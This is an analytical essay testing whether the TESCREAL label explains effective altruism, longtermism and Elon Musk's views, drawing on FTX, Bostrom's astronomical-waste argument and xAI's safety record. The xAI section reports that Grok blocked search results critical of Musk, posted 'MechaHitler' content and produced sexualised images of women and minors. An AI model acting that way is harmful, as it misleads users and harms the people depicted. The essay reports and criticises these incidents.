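Habryka's account of FTX supports Gebru and Torres better than the thought experiments do. He worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and ran its first two big conferences, then left in 2017 and revived LessWrong. He says that soon afterwards the Centre's leaders recruited ten or twenty of the movement's most capable people and founded Alameda Research, the trading firm associated with Bankman-Fried. By his account, about half the staff later quit, largely because of concerns about Bankman-Fried's character. Effective altruists kept vouching for Bankman-Fried, which Habryka thinks helped convince outsiders that FTX was the responsible cryptocurrency exchange. Habryka kept his own worries about the Centre private for years because people told him that airing them would cause drama, and he regrets doing so.

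This is one insider's self-critical recollection. It shows that a small network can direct talent, money and reputation to a single project, and that its members may hesitate to warn anyone else. They can do all of this without agreeing about the far future or the Singularity. Brennan describes parties in the same community where half the guests think the other half is driving humanity extinct. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the network has influence, but poor evidence that its members share a creed.

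Habryka thinks there is a real group that needs a name. He said that the acronym "is trying to solve a real problem", since the phrase he uses instead lists rationalists, effective altruists, AI safety and existential risk. He objects that opponents designed the word to ridicule people, and he compared adopting it to accepting the name "baby killers". His own phrase leaves out transhumanism and cosmism, so his version of the group is narrower than Torres's and centres on people who worry about catastrophe.

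Most of this evidence concerns prominent people. In an interview for the magazine Mindplex, the writer R. U. Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanism, asked Torres whether many ordinary members really accept the whole bundle. Bostrom's career can't show whether they do, because founders and leaders are the most likely to belong to several movements at once. Torres claims that many people who identify with one letter of the acronym also identify with others, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023).

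A proper test would use surveys of effective altruists and LessWrong readers to count how many in each group also call themselves transhumanists, how many are longtermists, and how many would put global poverty first. A large overlap between effective altruists and Rationalists would not show that either group wants to create posthumans. Respondents are also likely to be more committed than other members, so the results might overstate how much of the bundle a typical member accepts.

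### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres's historical argument has a similar gap. Huxley's involvement in both eugenics and transhumanism shows that one influenced the other, but not what transhumanists believe now, because people often adopt an idea without its original purpose.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their rhetoric to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and postmillennialism, the Christian belief that Christ will return after a long golden age. The genealogy is debatable, but even if it were correct, Gebru and Torres could still be right about AI, and no one would think they had to answer for the theologians. Transhumanists can make the same defence about Huxley.

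The ideologies' ancestry can still suggest what to look for in present-day writing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom spends one paragraph on selective breeding as a way to raise human intelligence. He notes "major political and moral hurdles", then sets the method aside because it would take generations and biotechnology would work sooner. He discusses breeding as a possibility and does not recommend it. Still, a reader who suspects some continuity with eugenics would notice that he gives slowness as a reason for setting it aside.

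People of Color in Tech cites a more troubling claim by Nick Beckstead, an early contributor to longtermism. Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. He does rank lives, which is what Gebru objects to, but by their economic effects rather than by heredity. He could have reached this conclusion without any influence from eugenics. Other people in the same movement give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Beckstead's argument is good evidence about one strand of longtermism, and the history of eugenics adds little to that evidence.

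### How far the label can reach

In May 2023 Gebru tweeted that Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle". According to People of Color in Tech, her reasons were that he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited people like Bostrom. He had also signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause. Later that year, she said he came from outside the bundle, which is consistent with the tweet if she thought he had since joined.

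Neither of her grounds shows that he had. Fear of rogue AI is not one of the seven ideologies, and a person can fear it simply because it might kill people alive today. Bostrom had written a famous book on the subject, so an author might well cite him without sharing his views on posthumans or the far future. Gebru may have meant only that Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, was lending his reputation to the movement's cause, but "fully" suggests more than that.

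The tweet is too brief to be fairly treated as a definition, but it shows how the label can undermine the theory behind it. Gebru and Torres claim that the ideologies explain why powerful people talk about extinction from AI. If talking about extinction is enough to place someone in the bundle, their claim becomes true by definition, and a scientist who came to the worry independently can no longer count as evidence against it.

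Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service in 2026 that the term TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. He also blamed Gebru and Torres for the lack of "serious intellectual engagement" with it, saying they use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder", that people have good reason to be upset about such a powerful and dangerous movement, and that people are using the "relatively new" term more and more.

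This addresses Lazar's complaint about tone but not his complaint about history. Gebru's remark that Hinton and Bengio came from outside the bundle supports him. Wider use of the term does not show that the category is sound either. Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, an opinion piece in the Catholic magazine Crisis, writes that many of the elites behind AI "adhere to TESCREAL", which he considers a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism". The acronym began as shorthand for several movements, but Sammons uses it as the name of a single movement with its own followers.

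## Does the label fit Musk?

Whether the label fits Musk depends on which of Torres's two tests is used. The strict test requires him to endorse at least four of the seven ideologies, while the looser one requires links to only two.

### The seven letters

Musk rarely uses the names of these ideologies, so it is not obvious what would count as endorsing one. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius (2023) asked Torres whether people in Silicon Valley's boardrooms would embrace the whole bundle. Torres conceded that many "wouldn't even use the word transhumanism", but thought they would say yes if asked whether they supported re-engineering the human organism. Asking about the ideas themselves seems fair, since people can hold a doctrine without knowing its name.

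The ratings below are based on what Musk has said and done. "Strong" means he has clearly expressed or acted on the central idea. "Weak" means he knows the people involved, or shares ideas that many outsiders also hold.

| Ideology | Evidence about Musk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Builds brain implants and expects human minds to live in robots | Strong |
| Extropianism | Shares its faith in progress through technology, but has no known part in the movement | Weak |
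| Singularitarianism | Expects AI to surpass all human intelligence within years and bring abundance | Strong |
| Cosmism | Wants intelligence to spread through the universe, but has not taken up Goertzel's wider programme | Weak |
| Rationalism | Little sign that he follows its methods | Absent |
| Effective altruism | Gave to AI safety and knows some leading members | Weak |
| Longtermism | Called MacAskill's book "a close match" and wants to maximise future consciousness | Strong, in its moderate form |

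The rating for singularitarianism rests on recent statements. In the 2026 podcast that thezvi reviewed, Musk said that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years. That summer, he told The Economist that humans would no longer be in charge by 2036 and that robots would produce so much that nobody would need money (Novak, 2026, *How Much Charity Would It Take for People to Like Elon Musk?*). On the podcast he also said he wanted to "maximize the probable light cone of consciousness and intelligence". A light cone is the region of space and time that anything starting from here could reach, so this ambition is longtermist whether or not he uses the term.

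Rationalism is the part of the TESCREAL label that most clearly doesn't fit Musk. He puts the risk of annihilation at 20%, as a LessWrong reader might, but Rationalists care about whether such numbers are accurate. Thezvi, who comes from that community, writes that a timeline from Musk "means nothing".

Musk therefore passes the looser test easily, but the evidence is strong for only three of the ideologies, one fewer than the strict test requires. Extropianism or cosmism could be the fourth. Brennan defines Extropianism as the belief that people should settle space and create posthuman minds, and Musk fits that definition. But this would count his rockets and brain implants twice. Whether he is a TESCREAList in the strict sense depends on whether the variations on transhumanism count as separate ideologies.

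The looser test has the opposite problem because it also includes critics of the bundle. Sirius edited a transhumanist magazine, knew Extropians and attended a Singularity conference, so he passes. But he calls billionaires like Musk "ruling class scary monsters" and thinks much of the bundle is fantasy. Torres would also have passed before leaving the movement. If Musk and these critics all pass, passing does little to explain why Musk acts as he does.

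### Musk and the effective altruists

Musk's dealings with effective altruists began with AI. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which spent the money on AI safety research grants. That August he sat on a panel about AI at EA Global, the movement's main conference. Bostrom gave a talk at the same conference on what is lost by delaying new technology, which EA Global (2015) published as *Nick Bostrom: Astronomical stakes*.

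Court filings from Twitter's 2022 lawsuit against Musk include text messages in which MacAskill offered, in March of that year, to put Musk in touch with Bankman-Fried, who was interested in buying Twitter and "making it better for the world". Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money" and whether MacAskill would vouch for him. MacAskill said he very much would. Nothing came of the joint bid. The messages show that a leading effective altruist saw Musk as a possible partner, but Musk asked what any buyer looking for money would ask.

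By 2026 Musk was insulting people from this circle. Thezvi quotes him as claiming that MacAskill had offered to help write a constitution (a document setting out the values an AI should have) for xAI's chatbot Grok. Musk objected that MacAskill had preached about falling birth rates for a decade without having a child, and wrote that "Constitutions should not be written by hypocrites". He made the same complaint about Amanda Askell, MacAskill's former wife, who shaped the character of Anthropic's model Claude, writing that "Those without children lack a stake in the future".

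Askell replied that she intended to have children, but already had a stake in the future because she cared about people thriving "even if they're not related to me". In this exchange Askell, not Musk, reasons like a longtermist, because the case for longtermism depends on caring about strangers who do not exist yet. Musk was tying concern for the future to having one's own descendants.

His view of charity is also far from effective altruism. According to Novak, Musk has argued that his companies are a form of charity. In 2021 the head of the UN's World Food Programme asked him for $6.6 billion to feed hungry people, and he gave money to his own foundation instead. The foundation gave out $474 million in 2024, but the vast majority went to a non-profit that runs a school for his employees in Texas. An effective altruist would object that the same money could almost certainly do more good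 elsewhere.

Musk differs most sharply from effective altruists over foreign aid. In 2025 he led DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, and boasted of feeding USAID, the main American aid agency, "into the wood chipper". He was cutting public money for programmes much like those that effective altruists support out of their salaries. USAID had paid for mosquito nets and preventive malaria medicine in poor countries, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many effective altruists rely on, directs donations to the same kinds of work.

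Torres could answer that longtermists care little about the poor who are alive now. That may be true of some, but indifference would be a reason to ignore foreign aid, not to spend months attacking it. Musk himself cited waste, fraud and the national debt. Thezvi notes that when podcast hosts asked Musk why any of this mattered if AI was about to make the economy vastly larger, he replied only that without AI and robots "we're actually totally screwed". A longtermist who expected superintelligence within a few years would have had better uses for so much political influence.

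### Safety before speed

Longtermists have a fairly definite view of how fast to develop dangerous technology. It comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), the paper Musk retweeted in 2022, which begins with what humanity loses by delaying the colonisation of space. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10<sup>13</sup> stars. A computer built around one star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. A human mind needs about 10<sup>17</sup>, so each star could run 10<sup>25</sup> minds at once and the supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> a second. Even with no simulated people, and ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

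Anyone who stopped reading there would conclude that humanity should hurry. Bostrom concludes the opposite, because a delay costs only a small part of the future while extinction costs all of it. Suppose that civilisation could flourish for *T* years, that each year is worth the same, and that the chance of getting that far is *p*. The expected value is then proportional to *p* × *T*. If people wait *d* years and thereby raise the chance by one percentage point, it becomes (*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *d*). The two are equal when

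*d* = 0.01 × *T* / (*p* + 0.01).

Since a probability cannot exceed 1, this delay is always at least 1% of *T*. If the future lasts a billion years, the delay is at least ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

If AI has a 20% chance of annihilating humanity, as Musk has estimated, and there are no other dangers, then *p* is 0.8. Cutting the risk to 19% would justify waiting about 12.3 million years, and even a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point would justify a ten-year pause. So for anyone who accepts the paper's premises, safety matters far more than speed. But the pause would have to reduce the total risk, so it would not help if a nuclear war was likely to happen in the meantime.

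Bostrom allows an important exception for utilitarians who think that people's obligations are mainly to those who already exist or will exist anyway, and not to people who might never be born. For these utilitarians, speed matters much more, because rapid progress might defeat ageing in time for people now alive to benefit. They would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people now alive will die of old age first.

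Musk's remarks in 2025 fit neither version well. At the launch of Grok 4 that July, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be. He added, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." He also called the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). Whether Musk lives to see the outcome makes no difference to Bostrom's main argument. Even a utilitarian who cared only about people now alive would want them to benefit from AI, not just to see it arrive.

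On the 2026 podcast, Musk doubted that AI was the risk that worried him most and said that "the important thing is consciousness". He thought it foolish to expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent, and hoped to give AI good values instead. This could make his position more consistent, because Bostrom defines an existential risk as a threat to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which need not be human. Someone who would accept conscious machines as successors to humans therefore has less to fear from losing control. But Musk would still have to make sure that the machines were conscious and had the right values, and he might get only one chance. Rob Bensinger, who works at the research institute Yudkowsky founded, replied that people could do "the obvious thing" and call for an international ban on superintelligent AI.

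### xAI's safety record

Musk could give a longtermist defence of building AI quickly. If other companies will build superintelligence anyway, having a more careful company in the lead might lower the risk. This defence works only if xAI is more careful than its rivals, and there is little sign that it is.

In February 2025 Grok blocked search results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation, although Musk wants the chatbot to be "rigorously truth-seeking". xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Grok's "MechaHitler" posts followed in July. In early 2026 Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised depictions of women in nine days, as well as images of minors, according to Newswav's *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'*. Regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States opened investigations.

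None of this was an extinction risk. A company could be bad at content moderation and still be careful about superintelligence, but only if it had people working on that. Thezvi writes that the few staff devoted to safety at xAI had all left by early 2026, and quotes a former employee who told The Verge that "Safety is a dead org at xAI". The former employee spoke anonymously and may have exaggerated, but Musk did not deny that the department was gone. He replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either. Both companies do have staff devoted to safety, as thezvi pointed out.

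Torres can answer that the bundle includes accelerationists, so Musk could be reckless and still be a TESCREAList. In Truthdig, Torres calls the accelerationists the "other dark side" of TESCREALism and expects them to leave "a trail of destruction". But the label would then apply to Musk whether xAI had an excellent safety team or none, so it could describe the future he hopes for but not explain how he runs the company.

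Musk does not fit well among the accelerationists either. Andreessen can favour speed without contradicting himself because he thinks the probability of doom is very low, but Musk has put it at 20%. A longtermist who accepted that estimate would have to favour a great deal of caution, and Musk's company has shown unusually little.

### Other explanations

Jacobin (2025) introduced its interview with Torres by saying that Musk's messianic view of himself "isn't just private delusion" but comes from an ideology he shares with other technology barons. Other writers also see a shared ideology, but a different one.

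Ranger and Ranger (2025), in *Muskian Futurism*, describe a mixture of futurism, cyber-libertarianism, anti-democratic "neoreaction", white supremacism and self-interest. They treat Musk's futurism mainly as marketing. He predicted in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by 2018, and later promised 10,000 kilometres of tunnel by 2020. They explain his warnings about AI similarly, since saying that a technology might destroy civilisation makes it seem powerful, which benefits anyone selling it. Their account explains the missed deadlines better than TESCREAL does, because a company can profit from an exciting prediction even if it turns out to be false. It is less convincing about his 2014 warnings, because he had no AI company of his own to promote then. It can also fit almost anything Musk does, because self-interest is one of its five elements.

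Cuenca and Caro focus on Musk's politics. They argue that he moved from Silicon Valley's usual faith in technology and markets towards illiberalism, and that lofty aims are "only a veneer" for his private interests. He once voted for Democrats, but later grew close to the governments of Viktor Orbán and Giorgia Meloni and spent almost $300 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024. Cuenca and Caro point out that he laughed at Chinese carmakers in 2011 and now wants trade barriers against them. TESCREAL explains very little of this, because Musk was already interested in Mars, AI and the far future when he voted for Democrats, so these interests can't by themselves account for the change. Cuenca and Caro treat longtermism as a late addition to views he already held.

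Science fiction better explains where Musk's picture of the future came from. Boucher and McAvan (2026) note in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist" of the kind Iain M. Banks described, and that his family office is named after Banks's novel *Excession*. On the 2026 podcast, Musk said Banks's books were probably the closest thing to a good future with AI. He also wants to build a mass driver, a machine for launching cargo without rockets, on the Moon, and cited a Robert Heinlein novel in which lunar colonists use one to bombard Earth.

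These books predate longtermism, so they are a plausible source for ambitions Musk had before he could have read MacAskill. They do not explain his politics, since Banks was a socialist who hated the super-rich. Boucher and McAvan accept TESCREAL as a description of the current ideology in Silicon Valley, but they think novels also give leaders there a ready-made way to imagine and justify what they are doing.

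The simplest rival explanation is self-interest. In May 2026 Musk agreed to lease a large xAI data centre to Anthropic, a company he had called "evil". SpaceX had absorbed xAI earlier that year, and in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026), the analyst Gil Luria says the deal would help "shore up" SpaceX's finances before it sold shares to the public. Self-interest can explain the deal without any theory about posthumans, but it does not easily explain Musk's 2015 gift to AI safety research or his backing of OpenAI as a non-profit.

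### Conviction or rationalisation

A person can believe something sincerely and also find it convenient. heise's *Missing Link* describes ideology both as a way to justify one's actions and as a mental filter that separates what matters from what doesn't. If Musk's beliefs only justify what he wants to do anyway, they should never require him to give up much. The most informative cases are therefore those where his beliefs conflict with his companies' interests.

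At least one case counts in Musk's favour. In August 2024 he tweeted that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. OpenAI opposed it. Musk's support was a real commitment because the bill would have applied to xAI too, but it was modest, since a tweet takes little effort and his rivals would have had to follow the same rules.

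Musk's support in September 2026 for an AI slowdown is weaker evidence. *Musk Backs Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* (Prior, 2026) reports that he posted "Dario is right", but a company that is behind benefits from a pause that also binds the leaders. The evidence would be much stronger if Musk had unilaterally stopped training larger models, or rebuilt xAI's safety team and given it the power to delay a release.

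In July 2026, the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote that if money won't matter in 2036, Musk should pledge to give his current wealth, about $1 trillion, to charity by then. Someone who believed the prediction would expect to lose almost nothing by agreeing, while someone who was using it to sell shares would expect to lose a fortune. Musk answered, "I am actually going to do something along these lines!" Novak was sceptical and found Musk's meaning unclear. A binding pledge would be good evidence that Musk believes what he says about AI. To show that he was also a longtermist, he would have to give the money to something like preventing pandemics or making AI safe, rather than to another school for his employees.
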